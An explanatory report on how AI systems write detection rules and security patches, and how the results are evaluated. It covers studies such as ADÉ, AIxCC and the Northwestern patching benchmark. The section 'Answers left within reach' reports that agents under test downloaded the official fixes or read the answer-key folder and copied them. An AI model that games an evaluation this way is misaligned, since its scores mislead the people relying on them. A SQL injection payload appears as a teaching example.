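Even a backtest with no false alarms leaves some uncertainty about how often a rule will raise them. If the rule flags none of *n* harmless events, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. After a clean test on 1 million harmless events, a network with 10 million events a day could still see up to about 30 false alerts a day. The calculation assumes that future activity resembles the stored logs, but two weeks of logs may miss a payroll job that runs at the end of each month.

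The bigger gap is that a replay can't test a rule against attacks that the logs don't contain. In the Wazuh experiment, Schafhauzer and colleagues reserved the label "critical" for a successful login from abroad. Their five days of logs contained no such login, so the replay didn't show whether the new rules would catch the most serious event in the organisation's profile. Log-only mode, in which the rule runs on live data without raising alerts, has the same gap until such an attack happens.

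A backtest can also mislead if the agent has used the same logs to refine its rule. An agent that sees a false alarm from `backup.exe` can exclude that program, and the next run over the same data will look better. Schafhauzer and colleagues therefore recommend testing the rule on later logs that were not used to write it. They also recommend staged tests of specific behaviours, such as slow password guessing, and expert review of rules that never fire. They argue that a score should reflect how much harm each error does, since calling a routine event critical is worse than confusing two neighbouring severity levels.

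### ADÉ and the held-out human rules

The email-security company Sublime Security compared its AI system with its human experts. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, ADÉ (Autonomous Detection Engineer), which receives one malicious email and writes a rule to catch others like it.

ADÉ first examines the email's headers, text, links, attachments and sender. It then searches Sublime's existing rules for similar threats and drafts a rule in the company's query language. A checker tests the syntax, and ADÉ must fix any errors before continuing. Next, ADÉ runs the rule on the original email and on past emails. Separate AI agents examine the results for false positives and easy evasions, and ADÉ revises the rule in response. A human reviewer then decides whether to approve it.

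For the comparison, the researchers hid one human-written rule at a time from ADÉ and gave it an email that the hidden rule would catch. They ran both rules on about 45,000 emails that people had submitted to Sublime over 14 days. Experts at the company had labelled the relevant emails as malicious or harmless. The paper lists 18 rules for testing and gives results for 11:

| Target of the rule | Human: true / false positives | Human score | ADÉ: true / false positives | ADÉ score |
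|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF with a scam phone number | 756 / 9 | 0.982 | 31 / 0 | 0.871 |
| Script in an image inside an attached email | 276 / 0 | 0.996 | 239 / 0 | 0.998 |
| Malware hidden in web code | 14 / 2 | 0.813 | 4 / 0 | 0.625 |
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 / 1 | 0.754 | 35 / 0 | 0.557 |
| Coinbase impersonation | 33 / 2 | 0.914 | 116 / 16 | 0.723 |
| Fake voicemail notice | 304 / 40 | 0.826 | 6 / 0 | 0.917 |
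| Fake Microsoft Dynamics form | 57 / 0 | 0.711 | 56 / 0 | 0.714 |
| Piano giveaway scam | 99 / 1 | 0.780 | 38 / 0 | 0.737 |
| Fake photo share | 231 / 9 | 0.913 | 202 / 0 | 0.963 |
| Explicit Google Group invitation | 10 / 0 | 1.000 | 7 / 0 | 1.000 |
| Lookalike domain | 8 / 2 | 0.800 | 6 / 0 | 1.000 |
| Total | 3,345 / 66 | | 740 / 16 | |

The totals count an email twice if two rules flagged it. Precision was 97.9 per cent for ADÉ's rules and 98.1 per cent for the human-written rules, but ADÉ's rules found only 22 per cent as many malicious emails as the human-written ones.

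The exception was the rule for emails that impersonate Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. ADÉ's version found 116 malicious emails, while the human rule found 33, but it produced all 16 of ADÉ's false positives. ADÉ's other ten rules had no false positives, while the corresponding human rules had 64.

The score in the table rewards precision and new finds:

```
score = ½ × (true positives / all matches
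             + unique true positives / all matches)
```

A unique true positive is a malicious email that no other rule in Sublime's collection catches. Including unique true positives in the formula makes sense because a rule that finds only what other rules already catch adds little protection. But the formula ignores coverage, the share of relevant attacks that a rule finds. A rule that matches only one email gets a perfect 1.000 if that email is malicious and no other rule catches it.

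ADÉ's voicemail rule scored higher than the human-written one, although it missed at least 298 malicious emails that the human-written rule caught. ADÉ's rule found 6 malicious emails, 5 of them unique, and scored ½ × (6/6 + 5/6) = 0.917. The human-written rule found 304, 264 of them unique, but also flagged 40 harmless emails, so it scored ½ × (304/344 + 264/344) = 0.826. The average scores across all 11 rules, 0.863 for the humans and 0.828 for ADÉ, hide most of the difference in coverage.

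Bertiger and colleagues acknowledge that ADÉ's rules are narrower and say the comparison is not entirely fair. ADÉ saw one email per rule, while the people who wrote the human rules worked from a large collection and meant to catch a broad type of attack. The researchers also left out false negatives, because nobody knows how many attacks a rule has missed and because they had not told ADÉ what its rules should cover. These are reasonable points in ADÉ's defence, but they do less to justify the score. The hidden human rule gives a minimum number of misses, as the voicemail case shows, and the paper could have reported that number for each rule.

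The precision figures may not hold for an ordinary mailbox. People had submitted the test emails for analysis, so malicious ones were probably far more common than in everyday mail. A rule with no false positives in 45,000 emails could still have a true false-positive rate of about 1 in 15,000, or about 67 false alerts a day at a company that receives a million emails a day. The paper also doesn't say whether the 45,000 test emails overlapped with the past emails that ADÉ searched while refining its rules. If they did, ADÉ could have adjusted its rules in advance to avoid false positives on the test emails.

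To estimate how easily an attacker could evade a rule, the researchers calculated a brittleness score *B* from 0 to 100:

```
B = 100 / (1 + e^(k × (R/P − x₀)))
```

*R* is the total reward for features that are hard to evade, such as a sender's reputation or the meaning of the text. *P* is the total penalty for exact matches on things an attacker can easily change, such as a domain name or internet address. The constant *k* sets how steeply the score falls, and *x₀* sets its midpoint. A rule's brittleness falls as its rewards increase relative to its penalties.

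ADÉ's rules averaged 69.1 for brittleness and the human rules 68.8. This is weak evidence that they are equally hard to evade, because the score depends only on what the rule contains. The researchers didn't try to evade any of the rules, and they list such tests as future work. The score also doesn't track how many malicious emails a rule finds. ADÉ's Coinbase rule was more brittle than the human one (71.7 against 59.8) but found more than three times as many.

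ADÉ's rules cost between $1.51 and $5.13 each in model use, averaging $2.55, and needed one to three attempts to pass the syntax check. The costs exclude the reviewer's time. Sublime can tolerate some false positives because a match normally leads to further checks by a model or an analyst and usually doesn't block the email by itself.

### Expert verdicts on network rules

Di Filippo and colleagues asked people who work with network rules to judge rules generated by DeepSeek-R1 70B, the best model in their tests. The researchers contacted 137 people and based the main results on 10 of them. For each rule, the participants saw a description of the network, its vulnerabilities and, where available, code that exploits them. They judged only 37.5 per cent of the rules positively, and in more than 70 per cent of cases they said they would not deploy the rule as it stood.

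The participants mainly complained that the rules were too general. One rule looked for a short sequence of bytes in SMB traffic without checking the protocol version, the type of message or the position of the bytes. A participant with more than ten years' experience expected ordinary file transfers to trigger it. Other rules used the wrong port, protocol or traffic direction. The participants rated the effort needed to repair the rules at 4.25 on a five-point scale. One said an engineer would have to research the vulnerability from scratch before starting the repair.

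The experts gave opinions on how the rules would perform without running them against labelled attacks and harmless traffic, so they may have rejected rules that work or approved rules that fail. The sample was also small, and four of the ten experts reported only one year of experience. The four with at least three years were harsher, rejecting the rules in 11 of 16 judgements.

The study used only open-weight models, and newer ones may write better rules. The drafting system also had no recorded traffic to test against. It checked syntax and returned errors to the model, but never showed the model harmless traffic that its rule had wrongly matched.

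## How an AI system drafts a fix and opens a pull request

A fix starts from a finding, a claim that a particular place in a program is vulnerable. The claim may come from a scanner, a bug report or another AI system, and it may be wrong. The drafting agent should therefore check that the flaw exists and find its cause before editing anything. After the edit, it has to test the result and explain the change to the human reviewer.

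### The search box, before and after

In Python, the search-box flaw described earlier could look like this:

```python
def find_products(db, text):
    query = ("SELECT name, price FROM products "
             "WHERE name LIKE '%" + text + "%'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The query is in SQL, the language that most databases use for commands. `LIKE` compares each product's name with a pattern in which `%` stands for any text. If a visitor types `lamp`, the pattern becomes `'%lamp%'` and the shop lists its lamps. But a visitor could also type this:

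```
' UNION SELECT email, password FROM users --
```

The apostrophe ends the pattern early, `UNION` adds the results of a second query, and the two dashes turn the leftover characters into a comment. This attack, called SQL injection, makes the page list customers' email addresses and passwords among the products.

The standard repair is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately:

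```python
def find_products(db, text):
    query = "SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name LIKE ?"
    return db.execute(query, ("%" + text + "%",)).fetchall()
```

The `?` marks where the database inserts the visitor's text after it has interpreted the command, so the text can no longer change what the command does. The database now treats the malicious input as a product name to search for. A search for `Levi's`, whose apostrophe caused an error in the old version, now works.

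An agent could easily get this wrong by leaving the percent signs in the query and writing `LIKE '%?%'`. Inside quotation marks, `?` is an ordinary character, so the database has no placeholder to fill and rejects every search, including legitimate ones. The attack would fail, and a scanner would probably report the flaw as gone because the visitor's text no longer enters the command. A test that searches for a lamp and expects to find one would expose the mistake.

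Each step of the process can leave something for a reviewer to check:

| Step | In the search-box example | Evidence for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the finding | Trace the visitor's text from the web page to the query | The path through the code, by file and line |
| Reproduce it | Run the malicious search on a test database | The input and the leaked rows |
| Locate the cause | Find the line that joins the strings, and look for others like it | The stated cause and the places searched |
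| Edit | Replace the query | The changed lines |
| Build | Start the program with the new code | The build log |
| Rerun the scan and the attack | Repeat both on the new version | A closed alert and an empty search result |
| Run regression tests | Search for ordinary products | Test results, plus a new test for the attack |
| Write the explanation | Say why the new query is safe | A summary, with any remaining doubts |
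| Open the pull request | Submit the change for review | One record that links all of the above |

The malicious search is stronger evidence than the written summary because a reviewer can rerun it in a few seconds. A well-written summary may be just as convincing when the fix is bad.

OpenAI's *Remediate a vulnerability backlog*, a guide to its Codex Security tool, asks for most of this evidence. The agent must report the exact commands it ran, their results, proof that the original problem no longer occurs, and anything still uncertain. The team supplies the rule that the fix must enforce, such as "a visitor's text never changes the command" for the search box. If the flaw is already fixed or the agent cannot reproduce it, the guide tells the team to record that and not force a change.

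### Confirming that the flaw is real

This step matters more as AI systems produce more findings. *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that Google's agents scan every code change the company deploys on its own infrastructure. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has used other agents to produce tens of thousands of findings in ten months. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how Mandiant filters them. Several agents assess each suspected flaw, and another agent sorts it into confirmed, disproven or rejected. Mandiant's consultants then try to reproduce each confirmed flaw by running a proof of concept (an input or script meant to trigger it) and discard any they can't reproduce.

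CodeMender, a fix-writing agent from Google DeepMind, reproduces the flaw itself. In the preview that Google opened to developers in July 2026, CodeMender builds a proof of concept and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the customer controls, before it writes a patch. Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026) reports Google's claim that this reduces false positives. OpenAI describes a similar step in Codex Security, which models the threats to a repository, looks for flaws in its history, and then tries to trigger the likely ones in a sandbox. Each finding in Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a plugin for its coding agent, comes with steps for reproducing the flaw.

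GitHub's newer service, agentic autofix, starts from an existing alert. *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (GitHub, 2026) doesn't list a step where the agent tries to trigger the flaw. If the alert was a false alarm, the agent could write an unnecessary fix, and the CodeQL rerun would still show the alert as closed.

Fuzzing avoids most of this uncertainty. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one crashes it, so each finding comes with an input that reproduces the crash. Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source projects, since 2016, and in July 2026 it began attaching patches from CodeMender to some of the reports. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Google's announcement of the change, Kilian and Ingram (2026) put the service's false-positive rate near zero. They contrast this with AI scanners, whose false reports take up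 maintainers' time.

### Finding the cause

In the search-box example, the line a scanner would flag is also the line to change, but in large C and C++ programs, a crash can happen far from the mistake that caused it. Mitchell (2025), in *Google Cloud Security launches CodeMender for bug fixes*, describes a crash report that pointed to a heap buffer overflow, in which a program goes past the end of a block of memory. CodeMender traced the problem to a different part of the program, which mismanaged its record of nested elements while reading an XML file. An extra length check at the point of the crash might have stopped that crash without correcting the record.

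CodeMender looks for these causes using language models and conventional analysis tools. Some of the tools examine the source code, while others monitor the program as it runs or compare the behaviour of the old and new versions. For an OSS-Fuzz report, CodeMender receives the crash details and the surrounding code, then explores several explanations in parallel.

### Testing the draft

GitHub says its agent usually takes two to four minutes to produce a fix, and describes the service as best-effort. According to the documentation, the agent reruns only CodeQL's standard security queries, so it can't confirm a fix for an alert that came from a team's custom queries or the optional "security-extended" set. The agent also accepts alerts from other companies' scanners, but GitHub doesn't guarantee the quality of those fixes.

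It is less clear how consistently the agent runs a project's own tests. In Help Net Security's interview *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, GitHub vice-president Marcelo Oliveira says that it runs them, but the launch announcement mentions only the CodeQL rerun. A reviewer should look for test results in the pull request. An ordinary search test would catch the error in the `'%?%'` draft, which a passing CodeQL rerun would not reveal.

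Google tests each OSS-Fuzz patch in an isolated environment to check that it compiles, stops the original crash, and doesn't break the functionality tests. So far, the service covers only C and C++ memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Enrolled projects receive patches by default but can opt out. Google withholds patches from any project whose guidelines restrict AI-written code.

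Google's engineers also review each proposed patch before the project's maintainers see it, but Kilian and Ingram call this review a temporary measure for the beta phase. Once it ends, maintainers may be the first people to read a patch, and many already complain about the time AI-written submissions take up.

Other checks rely on a second model's judgement. CodeMender uses one to look for ways a patch might break the rest of the application, and Anthropic's plugin uses a panel of agents to verify each patch. Such a check could find a problem that the project's tests don't cover, but its result is an opinion, which is harder for a reviewer to verify than a test. Google's AI Threat Defense, which combines CodeMender with the company's other security tools, generates new tests for each fix, according to Help Net Security's *Google AI Threat Defense targets attackers using AI to find flaws faster*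 (2026). A reviewer can read and rerun those tests, but a model that has misunderstood a flaw may repeat the mistake in the tests it writes.

### What reaches the reviewer

GitHub's agent opens a draft pull request that summarizes the fix, explains why it closes the alert and lists the checks the agent ran. The reviewer can ask for more changes by leaving a comment. AI Threat Defense also records which model wrote each fix and when. This record could help a team find related patches if one model's work turned out to be faulty.

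GitHub and OpenAI give different advice on how much to put in one pull request. GitHub lets a team select several security alerts and receive all the fixes in a single pull request. For code-quality problems, a team can assign up to 25 at once, according to GitHub's *Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix*. OpenAI recommends one finding at a time, with the smallest change that fixes it, so that a person can review the patch together with its evidence. Grouping suits 25 copies of the search-box fix much better than 25 unrelated fixes. When the fixes are unrelated, the reviewer has to work out which lines belong to which finding and can't merge the good fixes while holding back a doubtful one.

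All four companies leave the last step to a person. CodeMender changes nothing in a customer's repository without manual approval. OpenAI's help page says Codex Security only proposes a patch, which the team can turn into a pull request. The page also recommends running OpenAI's separate code-review tool on the result. Anthropic requires a person to review and approve every Claude Security patch.

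### Figures from the companies

Oliveira says GitHub, which makes Autofix, has observed a security backlog fix rate four times that of "human-only baselines". He attributes this to the previous version of Autofix, which only suggested fixes, so the figure doesn't measure the new agent's performance. He doesn't say how GitHub chose the baselines, and teams that use Autofix may already have been more determined to clear their backlogs. A higher fix rate also doesn't show that the fixes were correct. The same problems apply to his claim that Autofix saved developers more than 1.5 million hours of security review in 2025.

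Google's early figure for CodeMender, 72 fixes contributed to open-source projects in six months, shows that the agent can produce patches that Google's own researchers consider worth submitting. Google did not say how many attempts failed, so the figure doesn't give a success rate. An older Google report, *AI-powered patching* (Keller and Nowakowski, 2024), gives a success rate of 15 per cent for the company's Gemini model in fixing bugs that sanitizers caught during tests. Sanitizers are tools that detect errors such as memory misuse while a program runs. This figure also comes from Google itself, and the models have improved a great deal since.

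### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest outside test of AI-written fixes is a competition run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Seven teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse the competition's records and the teams' code in *SoK*, an overview presented at the USENIX Security conference. Several of these researchers belonged to competing teams, including the winner, and others worked for the organiser, but the scores come from the official competition database.

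The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The scored part consisted of 48 challenges based on 24 real open-source projects in C and Java, with 63 vulnerabilities, most of them planted by the organisers. In some challenges the system had to search a whole program, and in others only a recent change to it. It could submit four kinds of result:

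| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether a scanner's report is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links the results for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Early submissions earned up to twice as many points as last-minute ones. The penalty for wrong submissions rose steeply, from 6 per cent of a system's points on a challenge when half were wrong to 13 per cent when 60 per cent were. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs that all the teams had found, so a patch that stopped only its own team's input could fail. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes the winning team's patching system, notes that the organisers also checked patches by hand after the competition.

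Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities and patched 43 (68 per cent of the total and 80 per cent of those found), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). No single system matched these totals. The submission counts published by Zhang and colleagues imply that 99 of 202 patches were correct, not counting duplicates. Two teams, Theori and Fuzzing Brain, submitted 89 of the 103 incorrect patches, largely in bursts on a few challenges. Without the accuracy penalty, Theori would have finished second. The winner, Team Atlanta, submitted 37 patches, of which 31 were correct.

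All seven systems built the patched program and reran the triggering input, and six also ran the project's tests. Their designs otherwise varied. Team Atlanta used eight patching agents and stopped once one produced a patch that passed the checks. Shellphish, a university team, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to look for remaining crashes, and all 11 of its patches were correct. Zhang and colleagues warn that this perfect record may partly reflect strict filtering and the particular flaws Shellphish patched.

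Seven of the Java flaws went unpatched. Four were infinite loops, which hang the program without producing a crash report that an agent could use to find the cause.

The final ranking does not reliably show which system writes the best fixes, because many points depended on whether a system kept running. One challenge, based on the network-analysis program Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to the failure of two leading systems. Another team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code.

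The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects, with 12 patched.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines its figure of about $152 per task as the cost of any successful result, including a verdict on a scanner's report, so it isn't the price of a fix. At $152 each, the total spending of $359,000 would correspond to about 2,360 successes, but the teams made only 590 submissions of all kinds, excluding duplicates. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since one team alone submitted more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw. Dividing the total spending by the 43 patched vulnerabilities gives about $8,300 each, which includes the cost of searching for flaws and of seven teams working on the same ones. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 per correct patch, including the search.

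Drafting a patch for a known flaw costs far less. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave two agents using 2025 models the inputs that trigger each of the 63 vulnerabilities. Over three runs, Claude Code cost about $120 in model use and correctly patched 33 flaws, while a minimal agent from Team Atlanta cost about $222 and patched 31. Checking each agent's patches by hand took a person-week. The reviewers rejected 38 per cent of Claude Code's patches and 46 per cent of the other agent's, although all of these had passed every automatic check.

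## When a security fix counts as correct

Automatic checks missed many of the bad patches in Zhang and colleagues' experiment because correctness involves several questions, and each of the usual tests answers only part of one:

| Question | Usual test | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program build? | Compile it with the change | Almost anything, since the vulnerable version also builds |
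| Does the known attack still work? | Rerun the proof of concept | A different attack on the same flaw |
| Do the old functions still work? | Run the regression tests | Damage to behaviour the tests don't cover |
| Does the program behave as its maintainers intend on similar inputs? | Run the tests the maintainers wrote for their own fix | Whatever the maintainers overlooked |
| Does the change open a new hole? | Scan, fuzz or attack the new version | Flaws the tool can't detect or has no time to find |

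A successful build is the weakest evidence that a security fix is correct. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) had a Google Gemini model write 319 patches for 64 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. About 87 per cent compiled, but only 25 per cent both stopped the known attack and passed the functional tests. For flaws in input validation, where a program accepts data it should refuse, 95 per cent of the patches compiled and none fixed the flaw.

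### When a scanner falls silent

A scanner flags the search-box flaw because it can trace the visitor's text from the web page into the database command. The alert closes if a fix makes the text safe, but also if the scanner can no longer trace the text.

Suppose an agent rewrites the program so that one function saves the search text in a cache and another reads it back and pastes it into the query. If the scanner can't follow text through the cache, it reports no flaw, but a visitor can still type the malicious search and get the customers' passwords. Rerunning that search would expose the problem, so a proof of concept is better evidence of a fix than a closed alert.

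### Blocking one attack

An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the fix, such as the test program missing a file or running out of time. A careless check would then record the patch as working. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that avoids this mistake by recording each attack as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive.

Some flaws appear only occasionally, for instance when two parts of a program run in an unlucky order. If an attack works in one run out of five, a single test of an unfixed program will miss the flaw 80 per cent of the time, while ten runs will miss it about 11 per cent of the time. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, run each proof-of-concept attack ten times for this reason.

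Even a reliable test covers only the attack it contains. Iranmanesh and colleagues give the example of plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, where the two dots mean "one folder up", so the library would write the file outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that the file's full path starts with the path of the chosen folder. If that folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the check gives these results:

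```
/tmp/x/target/file.txt     accepted
/tmp/x/escape.txt          rejected
/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f       accepted
```

The last file is outside the chosen folder, but its path begins with the same characters. An attacker could reach it by naming the file `../target_EVIL/f`. More than nine years later, the maintainers changed the check to compare against the folder's path plus a slash, which rejects that path. Rerunning the original attack in the meantime would not have revealed the gap, because that attack would have failed.

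P2Patch looks for such gaps using two agents. One writes an attack and the other patches the program. The first agent then attacks the patched version, and every new attack that works becomes another test the patch must pass. In 41 per cent of runs across 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, the attacking agent found a different working attack after the patch had blocked the first.

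Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the finished patches with attacks that the agents hadn't seen. P2Patch blocked 84.7 per cent of the attacks that the official fixes also stop, compared with 78.1 per cent for a single pass by Claude Code. The difference was larger for attacks that the official fixes don't stop, with 62.5 per cent blocked compared with 42.1 per cent. The extra rounds help, but they don't prove that a patch is complete, because the attacking agent has a limited budget and may stop before it finds an attack that works.

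### Why vulnerable programs pass their tests

Regression tests check ordinary uses of a program, and the vulnerable version usually passes them too. A patch that does nothing would get full marks. Al-Maamari's results show how much this matters when the tests are the only check:

| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the attack and passes the functional tests | 79 | 24.8% |
| Passes the functional tests, but the attack still works | 33 | 10.3% |
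| Stops the attack, but fails a functional test | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fails on both counts | 164 | 51.4% |
| Doesn't compile | 42 | 13.2% |

Of the patches that passed every functional test, 29 per cent left the program open to the known attack. The problem was most common for flaws in permissions, where 7 of 20 patches were functional but insecure. But those 20 patches cover only about four vulnerabilities, with five attempts at each.

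The large group of patches that failed on both counts was probably not as bad as it looks. The median patch in the study passed 99.9 per cent of the functional tests, so many patches in that group must have failed only a few of them.

Al-Maamari also concludes that refining a failed patch is unlikely to help, because almost no patches scored close to a full fix. The scoring makes that result nearly inevitable, because half the score comes from security and a patch that fails the attack test gets zero for that half, however close it came. P2Patch's results suggest that refinement can help, since repeated rounds with working attacks improved its patches.

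The model in the Java study received the vulnerable code and one short prompt. It had no tools, so it couldn't compile its patch or try the attack. The paper calls the model Gemini 2.0 Flash in the introduction but Gemini 3.0 Flash, which Google released about a year later, in the description of the experiment. The low success rate is therefore poor evidence about current agents, but the tests would miss the same mistakes whichever model made them.

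### Two fixes for PHP's range()

In PHP, a language widely used for websites, `range()` returns a list of values between two endpoints. Le and colleagues describe a bug that made the call `range(9.9, [])` crash. The second endpoint, `[]`, is an empty array, which makes no sense as the end of a range, but a bad argument should produce an error message and not a crash. PHP gives each type of value a number: 5 for a decimal, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. The faulty code relied on these numbers, roughly like this:

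```
if either type number is 6 or more:
    if the two type numbers add up to less than 12:
        treat both values as numbers
    otherwise:
        read both values as text
```

The inner `if` is meant to send a pair of values to the numeric code unless both are strings. The type codes of two strings add up to 12, but so do those of a decimal and an array, so the program treats that pair as strings and crashes when it tries to read text that isn't there.

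PHP's maintainers replaced the addition with a direct check of the two types. Another plausible patch keeps the addition but raises an error just before the unsafe access if either value isn't a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing regression tests.

The maintainers' patch and the guard differ on `range(9.9, '0')`. The quotation marks make the zero a string, but PHP is supposed to convert it to a number and count down from 9.9 to 0.9. It does so with the maintainers' patch, but with the guard the call fails with an error. The guard could therefore break a website that passes a number from a form to `range`, because form input often arrives as text.

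The maintainers had added a test for this call, the only test that distinguishes the two patches. An AI system that wrote the second patch could truthfully report that the program built, the attack failed and all existing tests passed.

### Maintainers' tests on 112 bugs

Le, Shi and Xing, who work at Northwestern University, measured how often this happens. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, they took the tests that the maintainers had added with their fix and kept them from the AI agent. They then ran three generations of Anthropic's Claude models in the same open-source agent, OpenCode:

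| Model | Stopped the proof of concept | Passed regression tests | Passed maintainers' tests | Apparent fixes that failed maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped the attack for 101 of the 112 bugs, but 33 of those 101 patches failed the maintainers' tests. The models had nearly the same results on the regression tests.

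According to Le and colleagues, newer models have become better at suppressing symptoms but only marginally better at satisfying the maintainers. Their figures only partly support this. From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the pass rate rose by 16.9 percentage points on the maintainers' tests, compared with 12.5 points on the attack test. The change in failures fits the claim better, since they fell by more than half on the attack test but by less than a third on the maintainers' tests. Each model was run only once, and with 112 bugs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.7's 60.7 per cent pass rate on the maintainers' tests is about 52 to 70 per cent.

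Scores also depended on what the agent was told, though extra information helped it stop attacks more than it helped it pass the maintainers' tests. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the C and C++ projects, the share of attacks it stopped rose from 72 to 92 per cent, and its pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose from 28 to 36 per cent. In Go, showing the model the source code of the proof of concept raised its score on that test from 69 to 95 per cent and its score on the maintainers' tests from 42 to 48 per cent.

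### Answers left within reach

In separate trials with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5, some agents found the official fix and copied it:

- **Web search.** One agent searched for the faulty function and downloaded the maintainers' fix within its first four tool calls.
- **Project history.** Another searched the repository's history for an earlier, related bug. It found a change that matched the fix it needed and followed it almost line for line.
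- **Test files.** In an early version of the setup, an agent could read the folder that held the answer key. Its edits were identical to the official patch.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that searching the history was sensible, and a human developer would have done the same. The researchers blocked these routes in the main experiment, so the leaks don't explain the scores in the table. The models may still have seen some of the fixes in training, because all the bugs are old and public.

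The setup could also record a correct patch as a failure. In one trial, an agent fixed a bug in Fiber, a Go web framework, and added its own test to an existing file. The maintainers' test changed the same lines of that file, so the evaluation program couldn't insert it and recorded a failure. Such collisions affected up to about 32 per cent of cases in one full run. The researchers solved the problem by restoring the original test files before adding the maintainers' versions.

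For anyone comparing products, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* suggests asking a vendor whether its score includes maintainers' tests, whether the agent had internet access or the project's history, and how the vendor counted timeouts. Each of the five AI-agent benchmarks that Le and colleagues reviewed left at least one such problem unresolved.

### Sound fixes that fail the maintainers' tests

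A patch can differ from the maintainers' fix and still be good. The guard in `range()` closes the security hole but also rejects legitimate input, which a team under attack might accept for a day. Other tests may be too strict. A test that expects a particular error message will fail a patch that rejects the same malicious input with a different message.

giovannigatti (2026), in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, ran into this problem when testing five models. Five of the security tests rejected fixes that did solve the reported problem. Correcting them raised each model's score by 3 to 7 percentage points. If the Northwestern tests were wrong as often, Opus 4.7's score would rise from about 61 to at most 68 per cent, still 22 points below its score on the attack test. The two sets of tests are different, so this is only a rough guide. A hand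 review of Opus 4.7's 33 failed patches would give a better one.

Maintainers' tests can also be too lenient. P2Patch's benchmark includes 14 gaps in official fixes that the maintainers later closed, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. An AI patch with the same gap could have passed their tests. Passing is good evidence that a patch does what the maintainers wanted, but the patch may still not fully fix the vulnerability.

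### Six hard vulnerabilities

Tests on old bugs don't show how models handle flaws they can't have seen before. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a test with six recently disclosed flaws, including Copy Fail, which lets an attacker take full control of a Linux system, and others in Chrome, the Exim mail server and Google's Gemini command-line tool. The researchers chose flaws whose complete fixes needed changes in several files, functions or code paths.

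The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort. For each vulnerability, each model wrote 20 patches for every combination of three environments and nine prompts, or 6,480 patches in total. The prompts varied in how much they said about the flaw and whether it was true. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the published fix. That left 6,080, with the following results, some of which come from TechRadar's *Shock horror*:

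| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed legitimate behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left at least one attack path open | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

The researchers had expected more than 67 per cent of the patches to be clean. They call the faulty ones FLAWED, short for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". Even in the first two rows, more than a third of the patches were fragile, because they blocked the route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. 1Password reports on its research page that 17 per cent of the patches fixed the flaw robustly.

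It is unclear how much correct guidance in the prompt helps, because the published figures have changed. In August 2026, TechRadar reported a success rate of 65 per cent with correct guidance and 15.2 per cent with wrong guidance. 1Password's page, which mentions updates to the paper in October, now gives 31 and 15 per cent, without explaining why the first figure is lower. A team that diagnosed the flaw correctly could expect a clean patch most of the time at the earlier rate, but less than a third of the time at the later one.

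Both versions report that wrong guidance does harm. HeadTopics' Japanese article *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* reports that 24.7 per cent of the patches were clean when the models were given no suggested fix, and 7.4 per cent when they were given a plausible but wrong one. Some models kept following the suggestion even after their own tools had returned evidence against it. A developer who isn't sure of the cause may therefore get better patches by leaving their guess out of the prompt.

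### How far to trust the 26 per cent

The grading is the study's weakest point. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile flyingpenguin blog post that cites the full paper section by section, notes that the two models being tested also graded the patches. Their grades matched the researchers' reviews only 65.9 per cent of the time.

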